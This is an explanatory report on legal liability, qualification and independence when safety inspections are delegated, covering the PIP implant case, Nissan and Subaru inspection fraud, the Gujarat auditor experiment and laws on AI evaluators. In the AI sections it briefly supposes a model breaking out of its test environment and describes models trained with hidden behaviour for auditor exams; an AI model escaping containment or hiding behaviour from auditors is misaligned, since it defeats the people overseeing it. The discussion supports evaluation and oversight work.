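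The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued against non-delegable duties in 1956. He thought liability should rest with the person at fault, and that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them and seldom went bankrupt. Lady Hale answered that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Her answer is persuasive for a swimming business run by one person, but less so for a small manufacturer that hires a multinational inspection company.

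Lord Sumption also wanted to prevent "the exception from eating up the rule", so he set limits on non-delegable duties. The danger of an activity does not by itself make a duty non-delegable. A school is not liable for carelessness by the staff of a zoo or theatre that its pupils visit, and if its duty is only to arrange a service, it is not liable for how the contractor performs that service. He approved an earlier decision about a council that had hired a taxi firm to take children to school, where the council's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport.

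In one of the decisions he approved, a hospital had used an independent laboratory to analyse a tissue sample for someone it was not treating. The hospital was not liable for the laboratory's negligence, because that person had never been in its care. Delegated product inspections look more like this case than like the swimming lesson. A passer-by injured by a bursting pressure vessel was never in the manufacturer's custody, so the five features would probably not help them.

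Such a person might still rely on the older cases about unusually hazardous work, although Lord Sumption thought many of them rested on arbitrary distinctions. A statute could also help. He noted that if a statute imposes a positive duty on someone personally, they remain responsible after entrusting the work to others. Many safety duties come from statutes, so these duties may matter more for inspections than the five features.

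### A hirer that passed its safety duty to the contractor

The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite conclusion in *Seabright Ins. v. US Airways* (2011). US Airways was responsible for maintaining a luggage conveyor it used at San Francisco airport. It hired Aubry to maintain and repair the conveyor, and did not direct Aubry's work. The conveyor lacked safety guards that California's workplace regulations required. An Aubry employee, Anthony Verdon Lujan, was inspecting the conveyor when his arm got caught in its moving parts.

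SeaBright, Aubry's insurer, paid Lujan workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance that covers injuries at work, then sued US Airways to recover the money. Lujan joined the suit. A lower appeals court held that the airline could not delegate its duty to provide the guards. The state's Supreme Court disagreed. It held that US Airways, by hiring Aubry, had implicitly delegated to Aubry whatever duty it owed Aubry's employees to keep that workplace safe. This included the duty to notice that the guards were missing and to take reasonable steps to deal with the hazard.

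The court's reasoning relied heavily on workers' compensation. Lujan was already sure of some compensation, and the airline had presumably paid for his insurance through the price of the contract. The law also protected his employer, the contractor Aubry, from an ordinary negligence suit, so it seemed unfair to make the airline pay full damages when Aubry alone controlled how to do the work. And if Lujan could sue the airline, he would be better off than an injured worker whose employer had not been hired by anyone else.

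The lower court had noted that the duty to fit guards existed before Aubry arrived. The Supreme Court accepted that a company cannot delegate a duty that predates the contract, but reasoned that US Airways could have owed nothing to Aubry's employees until it hired Aubry. This is a fine distinction, because the guards had been missing all along. The court also never decided the basic question of whether the airline owed Aubry's workers a duty under the regulations. The airline had assumed for the sake of argument that it did.

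Justice Werdegar agreed that US Airways should win, but only because there was no admissible evidence that the missing guards had caused the accident. She thought the majority had ignored what the legislature wanted. California's workplace law allows the state to cite an employer for hazards at a shared site even if the hazards endanger only another employer's workers. In her view, the employer therefore owed those workers a duty it couldn't delegate. She warned that the majority's rule threatened "an erosive effect on workplace safety".

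The holding is narrow. If the conveyor had injured one of the airline's own employees, US Airways could not have blamed Aubry. The airline would also have had difficulty escaping liability if Aubry's negligence had injured a bystander, because California courts have severely limited a hirer's ability to escape such claims. The court cited its own 1968 decision in *Maloney v. Rath*, under which car owners cannot delegate their duty to have working brakes. An owner whose faulty brakes cause a crash is liable even if a mechanic hired to inspect them missed the fault.

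*Maloney* is the better guide for most delegated inspections, because the people at risk from an unsafe product are usually outsiders who had no part in hiring the inspector. The girl in *Woodland* depended on others to check that she was safe, whereas Lujan's employer had taken on that job itself and had insured him. But insurance doesn't fully explain the Californian approach. A year before *SeaBright*, the same court rejected an injured contractor's claim because he had taken responsibility for safety along with the work, even though he had no right to workers' compensation.

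### When the certifier itself is liable

An injured person may also want to sue the inspector, especially if the manufacturer has no money. This happened with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world. The design PIP submitted for approval specified a medical silicone gel made by Nusil. Criminal investigators later found that PIP had used a different gel since October 2002. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Courts convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

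PIP needed a certificate to sell its implants in the European Union. Under the rules at the time, a manufacturer had to choose and hire a "notified body", an independent organisation that EU governments recognise for this work, to assess its quality system and the implant's design. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007.

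Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), between 1998 and 2008 TÜV made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

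A German appeal court rejected her claim. It saw TÜV's contract with PIP as a private matter between the two companies, and held that certification was meant to meet the conditions for selling the product, not to protect patients. It also found the announced visits sufficient, since nobody had suspected anything. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

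The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine products or read the manufacturer's business records. But it did have a "duty to be alert". If evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court reasoned that a notified body needs some discretion, but could not do its job if it were free to ignore warning signs.

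The Court of Justice also held, contrary to the German court, that a notified body's work exists to protect the device's end users, though this did not automatically give them a right to sue. The EU directive contained no rules on compensation, and its requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance was not enough to create such a right. National law would decide when a patient could recover money, but it could not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

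French courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. TÜV had made 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and 2010 without noting a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and a company from the same group liable in 2013, and that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared them in 2015. In 2018 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, threw out the 2015 ruling and, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018), sent the case to a different appeal court.

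In February 2021, in a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found TÜV liable and said it was the first appeal court to do so. The Paris court also found TÜV liable three months later. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*, TÜV's lawyer complained that the Paris ruling contradicted both the Court of Justice and a January 2021 ruling from Versailles.

In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the deciding fact was a mismatch between how much Nusil gel PIP bought and how many implants it made. PIP's purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards, and some told the criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. The court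 called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

TÜV had argued that nobody could expect it to make this comparison unless it already had reason for suspicion. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, separate this type of implant from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also said that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. These are fair points about a single year's figures, but they are weaker for a year in which PIP made 20,000 implants and bought no approved gel. TÜV treated the purchasing records as something it need only examine after a warning, but its auditors had already checked records that contained one.

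TÜV Rheinland's French sister company had supplied auditors for the work. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), decided the same day, held this subcontractor liable for its own failings. Its auditors had taken part in the audits and signed the final reports. They had played down the deviations they found, recommended that PIP keep its certification, and grown steadily closer to the company. Delegating the audits to a subcontractor therefore added another liable party without removing the notified body's own responsibility.

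The court allowed claims against TÜV by patients and distributors outside the European Union, because the CE mark on the PIP implants had given them confidence too. Women with the implants could also claim for anxiety, after health authorities recommended regular checks and, in some countries, removal.

The court partly overturned both appeal rulings because of contradictions over dates. The Aix court had blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001, although the fraud only began in late 2002 and TÜV should have detected it at the audit of November 2004. The Paris court had held that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006, while also finding that the gel purchases had been suspiciously low before then. A certifier is therefore liable only for the harm that followed once it should have acted.

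The manufacturer still has primary responsibility for making its product comply, as the Court of Justice made clear. But PIP was insolvent, so in practice TÜV was the obvious defendant with money.

### Laws on AI developers

Lord Sumption distinguished a duty to do something from a duty to arrange for someone else to do it. This distinction also helps sort AI laws, which may require a developer to evaluate its model, to have an outsider audit it, or to publish and report information.

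The EU AI Act puts its duties on the provider, broadly the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

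A provider keeps these duties when it hires an outside evaluator to do the testing. It must still ensure that the model is properly evaluated, and it would pay any fine. This follows from the Act's placing the duty on the provider, though the Act has no sentence about evaluation as explicit as the one in the nuclear rule. The Act does not specify whether someone harmed by a model could sue a careless evaluator for damages. National law would probably decide that, by the reasoning in *Schmitt*.

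Illinois SB 315 deals with annual independent audits. A developer cannot audit itself independently, so it can meet such a requirement only by hiring an auditor. If it chose the auditor with care and gave it proper access, it could reasonably argue that the auditor's mistakes did not breach the audit requirement. That argument would not extend to the separate duty to run a safe development process, because a favourable report is only evidence about the process. A developer should not count on a clean audit for legal protection unless a statute expressly provides it.

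New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state. An evaluator can supply findings for both, but the developer still has to publish and report. Delegation complicates incident reporting because the evaluator may learn of an incident first. If an evaluator sees a model break out of its test environment on a Friday and tells the developer the following Wednesday, the two may disagree about when the developer knew. The Buck Town board treated the contracting officer as knowing what he should have known, and a regulator could make the same argument against a developer that had not required its evaluator to report promptly.

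## Checking that an inspector is qualified

A duty holder accountable for an inspector's mistakes has good reason to check beforehand that the inspector can do the job. Nondestructive testing, which includes X-ray and ultrasonic examination of welds, has one of the most developed systems for proving an inspector's competence.

### The three levels in nondestructive testing

The two main documents on certifying people in nondestructive testing are ISO 9712, an international standard, and SNT-TC-1A, a recommended practice from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing that is common in the United States. Under both, each certificate covers one method at one of three levels, so an ultrasonic certificate doesn't entitle anyone to read X-ray films.

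| Level | What the holder may do | What the holder can usually sign for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up equipment and run tests from written instructions, under supervision | Having done the test and recorded the result |
| 2 | Choose the technique, write instructions for Level 1 staff, interpret results | Whether the result meets the code |
| 3 | Choose the method, write and approve procedures, run a test facility | The procedure itself, and anything a Level 2 can sign |

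The table follows ISO 9712. American practice gives Level 1 staff a little more room to accept or reject parts under written instructions.

Candidates need classroom training and supervised experience, in amounts that depend on the method. At Level 1, the classes take about two days for penetrant testing, in which a dye seeps into surface cracks, and at least a week for ultrasound. Candidates for Levels 1 and 2 then sit written papers and a practical exam on specimens whose flaws the examiner already knows. ISO 9712 requires at least 70% in each part. Level 3 candidates answer harder papers on materials and procedures, and must also have passed the Level 2 practical. Everyone takes a yearly eyesight test, reading very small print at about 30 centimetres, with glasses if necessary. They must also be able to distinguish the colours or shades of grey their method relies on.

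The two systems differ most in who issues the certificate. Under ISO 9712, an independent certification body issues it for up to five years, and the employer then authorises the holder for particular jobs. Under SNT-TC-1A, the employer certifies its own staff using its own written procedure. The employer knows the equipment and products better than an outside examiner, but it also has an interest in passing candidates, because a failure can leave a shift unfilled.

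### What accreditation adds

A personal certificate doesn't show that the inspection firm sent the certified person, calibrated the instrument or allowed enough time. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, requires the firm to define the competence that each kind of inspection needs, authorise inspectors accordingly and monitor them at work. The firm must also maintain its equipment, use documented methods, keep records and protect its impartiality.

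A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses the firm against the standard. Its assessors normally watch some inspections and return periodically. The accreditation covers only a listed scope, so a firm accredited to inspect lifts may not be accredited for pressure vessels. Assessors also see only a sample of the firm's work. TÜV Rheinland was officially recognised as a notified body throughout the years it missed the fraud at PIP.

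### Borrowed stamps at Nissan and Subaru

Japanese carmakers inspect each new car for the home market on behalf of the transport ministry (MLIT). Each maker certifies its own final inspectors under internal rules, so the state has delegated both the inspection and the decision about who is qualified to do it.

On 18 September 2017, ministry officials visited a plant that builds cars for Nissan and found improper final inspections. Nissan's *Report summary of final vehicle inspection issue at plants in Japan* (2017) describes how trainees at five plants routinely carried out these inspections and stamped the inspection sheets with name stamps borrowed from certified inspectors. Some plants kept a ledger of the loans, and some foremen bought spare stamps without telling the inspectors whose names were on them. The practice was normal at many of the plants by the 1990s and may have existed at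 one since 1979.

Certification at Nissan was unreliable too. Plants cut the required classroom hours, and staff at several of them handed out the answers with the exam papers, let candidates use their textbooks, or corrected answers before submitting the papers. An inspector could therefore hold a genuine stamp without having been properly tested.

At N-Prime, people stamped for a check that nobody had made, whereas at Nissan somebody usually did the check but the record named the wrong person. An auditor who read only the sheets would have found nothing wrong. An auditor on the factory floor might have noticed, so on audit days foremen moved the trainees to other work or gave them inspectors' badges. They deceived the ministry, Nissan's headquarters and outside ISO assessors this way. During the September visits some employees also gave officials inaccurate information, and staff altered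 or deleted documents.

Nissan told its plants to stop the practice, but some continued. It then had to arrange the re-inspection of about 34,000 vehicles built between 20 September and 18 October, after the practice was supposed to have ended (Nissan, 2017).

The ministry asked other carmakers to check their own plants. In a first statement that October, Subaru (2017) described an unwritten rule under which inspectors awaiting promotion borrowed a certified colleague's seal. Only four people were in that position on 1 October, but the practice had lasted more than 30 years and may have begun in the 1980s, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. A factory-floor manager decided when a trainee had reached "100% proficiency" at an inspection station. In its later countermeasures plan, Subaru (2017) admitted that staff had given some candidates the exam questions and answers in advance. It also revoked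 the certificates of 24 of its 291 working inspectors, whose required experience came from jobs that hardly counted as inspection.

The Nissan recall notice in MLIT's *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2017) covered about 1.16 million vehicles, and MLIT's recall notice for Subaru covered about 395,000.

Nissan traced the practice partly to job cuts, which it had made at a uniform rate across each plant without allowing for the months it takes to train a final inspector. Foremen thought a skilled trainee was good enough, and the training rules fitted the real work so badly that some inspectors felt justified in ignoring them. Employees knew about the whistleblowing system but didn't expect a report to change anything. Subaru's *Investigation Report and Countermeasures to Prevent Recurrence of Nonconforming Final Vehicle Inspection* (2017) reports that a law firm likewise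 found an excessive focus on technical skill and doubts about whether the rules were reasonable.

Nissan said the managers in charge of quality at its plants were completely unaware of this. But in an order announced the following March, the ministry held the whole organisation, including top management, heavily responsible (MLIT, 2018). Nissan had repeatedly obtained approval for new models by filing inspection rules that its plants did not follow.

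### Did the breach make the cars unsafe?

Nissan did not believe that the failure had affected safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Nissan recalls 1.3 million vehicles for re-inspections*. There is some support for this view. Experienced people had judged the trainees competent at the stations where they worked. When Subaru retested its certified inspectors late in 2017, all passed. Subaru also said that its exported cars met the inspection rules of the countries they went to, which suggests that the breach was partly a matter of Japanese legal formalities.

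However, Subaru's retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came after extra training and covered the certified inspectors of 2017, not three decades of trainees. Later discoveries were also more worrying than the missing certificates. Nissan (2018) found faults in its inspections that may have led to wrong pass or fail decisions, and prepared another recall. Just Auto reported that an investigation at Subaru found inspectors had falsified checks on brakes and speedometers. Subaru blamed excessive workloads, which certifying inspectors would not have fixed. It couldn't say how many cars were affected, because the evidence came from employees' testimony.

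A breach of qualification rules removes one reason for believing that a car is safe, but it doesn't show that the car is unsafe. Nobody could tell from a stamp who had inspected a given car, so the two companies had to inspect the cars again to replace the lost evidence. The breach is also a warning sign, because people who treat one rule as a formality may treat others the same way. Two companies are too few to show how often this happens.

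### Questions to ask before hiring an inspector

These cases suggest what a duty holder should ask about the person who will do the work:

- In which method is the inspector competent, and at what level? The answer should match the job, so a Level 1 certificate isn't enough for someone who will decide alone whether a weld passes.
- On which equipment? A person who learned on a simple ultrasonic probe may need more training for an instrument that builds up an image from many small ones.
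- Who tested the inspector? If it was the employer, the duty holder can ask to see the exam papers and find out who supervised the exam.
- How recently? The date of the last similar inspection matters as well as the date on the certificate.
- Can the inspector stop the work? The product assurance inspector at N-Prime could have delayed the lift and didn't. It may be more revealing to ask when the inspector last stopped a job, and what happened next.

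The duty holder must also make sure that the qualified person carries out the inspection. Nissan and Subaru gave their certified inspectors red caps and displayed the inspectors' photographs near the production line. An uncertified worker can borrow a cap as easily as a stamp, but would find it harder to pass for the person in a photograph.

### What would qualify an AI evaluator?

The same questions apply to people who test AI models, but good answers are harder to get. No equivalent of ISO 9712 appears to be generally recognised for this work. Existing credentials mostly cover related fields. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify how a company manages AI. Someone could hold ISACA's certificate and work for a body that meets the ISO/IEC standard without having tested whether a model can break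 into a computer network.

The skills an AI evaluator needs depend on the test, just as a weld inspector's depend on the inspection method. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes a biologist, while testing its hacking ability takes a security specialist who can also keep the model inside the evaluation environment. The evaluator's equipment includes the software that lets the model use tools and take many steps in a row. If the evaluator sets this up badly, the model will seem less capable than it is, much as a badly exposed film can hide a crack in a weld. The developer may then wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

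A practical exam seems possible in principle. An examiner could train hidden behaviour into some of a set of models, give candidates the whole set, and score candidates on both the hidden behaviour they find and their false alarms. Researchers have already built such models to test auditing methods. The examiner could also leave a route to the internet open in the evaluation environment and check whether candidates close it before starting the model. There is no exam of this kind that developers and regulators accept.

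### California's two laws

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither creates an exam for auditors. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely voluntary test of a model's abilities would probably not count.

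To register, an auditor must list any relevant certifications or accreditations, but the law doesn't require any. It must also file its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The people on each audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do the audit competently. This is sensible for work that mixes biology, security and statistics, but the auditor decides whether its own team is good enough. The agency may later adopt further standards of competence, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the competence rule. Those standards require competence, but an accountancy licence isn't evidence of skill at testing AI models.

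Every audit report must identify any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keep the supporting documents for ten years. The state must make clear that registration is not an endorsement, which matters because people could easily mistake a registration number in an advertisement for one.

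SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant has staff with enough technical expertise. Its procedures for suspending an organisation must account for doubts about competence, lapses in cybersecurity and false statements in audit reports.

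The scheme does not require developers to hire a designated organisation. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had the state publish safety standards for AI models. The enacted law contains no such standards, so the value of a designation will depend heavily on the criteria the agency writes. Neither law gives an auditor the power to stop a test or a release.

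### Accreditation now or later

The argument for starting a scheme now is that developers will hire auditors anyway. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, many audits will happen before California has its criteria or register, and developers will choose auditors on reputation and price. An early scheme could at least require auditors to document their methods and disclose what they could not test.

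The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature". Citizen Portal reported that the Chamber's witness told legislators the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to audits of questionable quality and breed distrust. The bill's author accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document the basis for claims about their methods. This only partly answers the objection, because an auditor can thoroughly document a poor method.

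Qualifications for AI evaluators may go out of date quickly. A five-year certificate suits weld inspection because steel and ultrasound behave much as they did five years ago, but a technique that brings out the full abilities of one AI model may be inadequate for its successor a few months later. If evaluators had to follow certified methods that they knew were out of date, they might come to regard the rules as Nissan's inspectors did. Exams can also reward the wrong knowledge, even in a slow-moving field. Subaru found that its own exam had relied too much on memorised figures and terms.

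SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, which helps only if the reviews keep pace with the models. It would probably be better to split the qualification in two. The skills needed to contain a model, design a fair experiment, keep records and report gaps change slowly enough to certify for several years. The skills needed to draw out a model's abilities change faster, so evaluators could take a short practical exam on a recent model at least once a year.

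## Making the inspector independent of the party inspected

A qualified inspector may still overlook a fault if reporting it would mean losing the next contract. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had enough training to question PIP's purchasing records, but PIP had chosen and hired their firm and knew the dates of their visits in advance. Independence is harder to check than qualification because companies often promise an "independent" inspection without saying which kinds of control they have given up.

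### Five kinds of control

An inspected company can influence an inspector in at least five ways. The contract and a few related documents usually show which of these the company could use.

| Control | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who appointed the inspector, and from what list | The company can reject an inspector without giving a reason |
| Pay | Who sets the fee, and when | The fee depends on the result, or is too low to cover the work |
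| Access | Who decides what the inspector sees, and on what day | The company picks the samples, or hears of every visit in advance |
| Report | Who receives the report, and who can change it | The company can edit the findings or keep them to itself |
| Future work | Who decides whether to hire the inspector again | The company can drop an inspector after a bad report |

A company may control some parts of its inspection and not others. If a regulator picks the inspector, sets the fee and bills the company, the company pays but gains no influence over the inspector. A company that had no say in choosing the inspector can still tidy up the workshop beforehand if it chooses the date of the visit.

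Inspectors have good reason to show a company the draft report, since the company may spot a wrong part number or a misread drawing. But the company could also use the review to soften the conclusions. One safeguard is for the inspector to send the same draft to whoever will rely on the report, so that they can see any later changes.

An inspector can pass all five checks and still trust the inspected party too much. NASA's board feared this of the former Lockheed employees who oversaw their old colleagues, so an inspector's past jobs are worth checking too. The same questions apply to a firm that tests an AI model for its developer.

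### Type A and the rest

ISO/IEC 17020 also classifies inspection bodies by how separate they are from what they inspect. The 2012 edition had three types. A type A body was separate from everyone with a stake in the product. A type B body was a distinct part of a larger organisation and inspected only for that organisation. A type C body also belonged to a larger organisation, but it could work for outside customers and didn't have to be a distinct department. The new edition keeps type A and merges the other two into "type non-A", according to the summary in iTeh's *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*.

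NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, sets out the tests for a type A inspection body. The inspection body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or competing items. The inspection body may not be part of a company that does any of this, and no such company may be able to influence its results through a contract or through shared owners, board members or senior managers.

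Because a type A body may not buy the kind of item it inspects, a customer's own inspectors don't qualify, even if they have no ties to the maker. A government inspectorate can qualify. Under the 2012 edition, European Accreditation advised that an inspectorate with the power to impose fines could be type A if it had no part in making, owning or running what it inspected. The new edition requires type A bodies to be independent of regulators too, so accreditation bodies may have to reconsider that advice.

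A type non-A body needs safeguards that keep its inspections separate from its other work. The same person may not make and inspect the same item, unless the rules for that kind of inspection explicitly allow it and it doesn't compromise the results. NATA notes that one body can be type A for some inspections and non-A for others, so a buyer should ask which type applies to the particular job.

Type A status mostly concerns ownership and management, so it doesn't address some of the five controls. An inspection firm with no stake in any factory could be type A even though a factory picks it, pays it and decides every year whether to rehire it. The test about contracts would probably catch a clause that let the factory rewrite the findings, but not an ordinary fee agreement, which doesn't give one company authority over another. The standard also forbids paying inspection staff in a way that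 influences their results, but the firm can still lose a customer by being strict.

### Gujarat's outside auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat relied on outside auditors of this kind to measure industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the original scheme and a two-year experiment in changing it.

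Gujarat's pollution control board regulates about 20,000 plants, and its own inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. In 1996 the state's High Court therefore ordered the plants most likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its air and waste water, and sent a report to both the plant and the board.

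The court's rules covered auditors' qualifications and independence. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the board never followed up the reports, but it lost the case.

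### How the experiment worked

The researchers worked with the board and studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. These were the small and medium-sized plants there that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

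- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but nobody announced the visits. Half of them took place within 10 days of the audit.
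- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by the usual spread of the back-check readings. This put dust and waste water on the same scale. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

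Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings under both systems.

### False reports and pollution

Dust from boiler chimneys, for example, had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

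The back-checks didn't cluster where the auditors' readings did. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires or the government setting the limit to suit industry. Duflo and colleagues also noticed that the back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so the auditors probably wrote down a safe number without measuring anything, which is a false sign-off.

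The new system made the reports much more honest, though not completely.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Better auditors don't seem to explain the change. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new system. This suggests that much of the dishonesty came from the arrangement rather than the character of particular firms. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with back-checks gives an estimate in the same direction, but the sample is small enough that chance could account for it.

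About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if the dirtiest plants skipped filing under only one system. But filing rates were similar in both groups, and the main findings held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that didn't file.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again, both at plants that had filed reports and at plants that hadn't. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

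The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because most of the reduction came from plants that had been far above them. The board ordered a power cut or threatened closure in more than 70% of the cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of the cases where pollution was over the limit by less than half. Plants seem to have cleaned up where they expected the board to act on an honest report. More honest inspection might have achieved little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

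### What made the difference

The experiment tested the four parts together because there were too few plants to test them separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the money and still skip the readings. With back-checks but no assigned auditors, plants can still look for a lenient firm. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has little choice but to invent some of them.

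Some separate evidence suggests that paying auditors a bonus for accuracy mattered. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the old system showed no such jump. This evidence rests on a comparison over time and not on random assignment, so something else that changed that January could be responsible. There are also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system once a back-check there had surprised them.

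The package took only three of the five controls away from the plants: selection, pay and the decision on future work. Plants under both systems still knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters harder on the day. Auditors also still sent their reports to both the plant and the board. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about the effect of surprise audits or of keeping drafts from the company.

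### From pollution to safety inspection

The authors believe the conflict of interest exists wherever a company hires its own auditor, and in 2013 they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. In support, they cite a study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

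That makes the incentive a reasonable concern in safety inspection as well. But the Gujarat results don't establish how large the effect would be in safety inspection, or that 29% of weld inspections are false. Prices in Gujarat were so low that honest work was hardly possible, and inspectors who already do most of their work properly have less room to improve.

Back-checks are also easier for pollution than for many safety inspections. A chimney still gives off smoke ten days later, so a college can measure it again, but nobody can see the root of a weld once later passes have covered it. A safety scheme that copied the Gujarat package would need to do its back-checks while the work was still visible, or rely on evidence that a second inspector can read later, such as X-ray films.

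The experiment lasted only two years, and the authors warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers later promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. That shows official interest, but it isn't a second test of the results.

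### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Aircraft certification in the United States relies on people who are far less independent of the companies they check than Gujarat's auditors were. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it has long let private engineers make some of the necessary findings. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization scheme, which gave manufacturers more authority to do this work themselves.

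Under the scheme, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of company employees who act as the FAA's delegates. A delegate examines a design or a test result and decides on the FAA's behalf whether it meets the rules. The FAA oversees the unit, makes some findings itself and issues the final approval. The delegates stay on the company's payroll, so the company has some influence over all five controls. In ISO/IEC 17020's terms, such a unit could only be type non-A.

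Boeing had a unit like this when it developed the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in those conditions. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know it existed.

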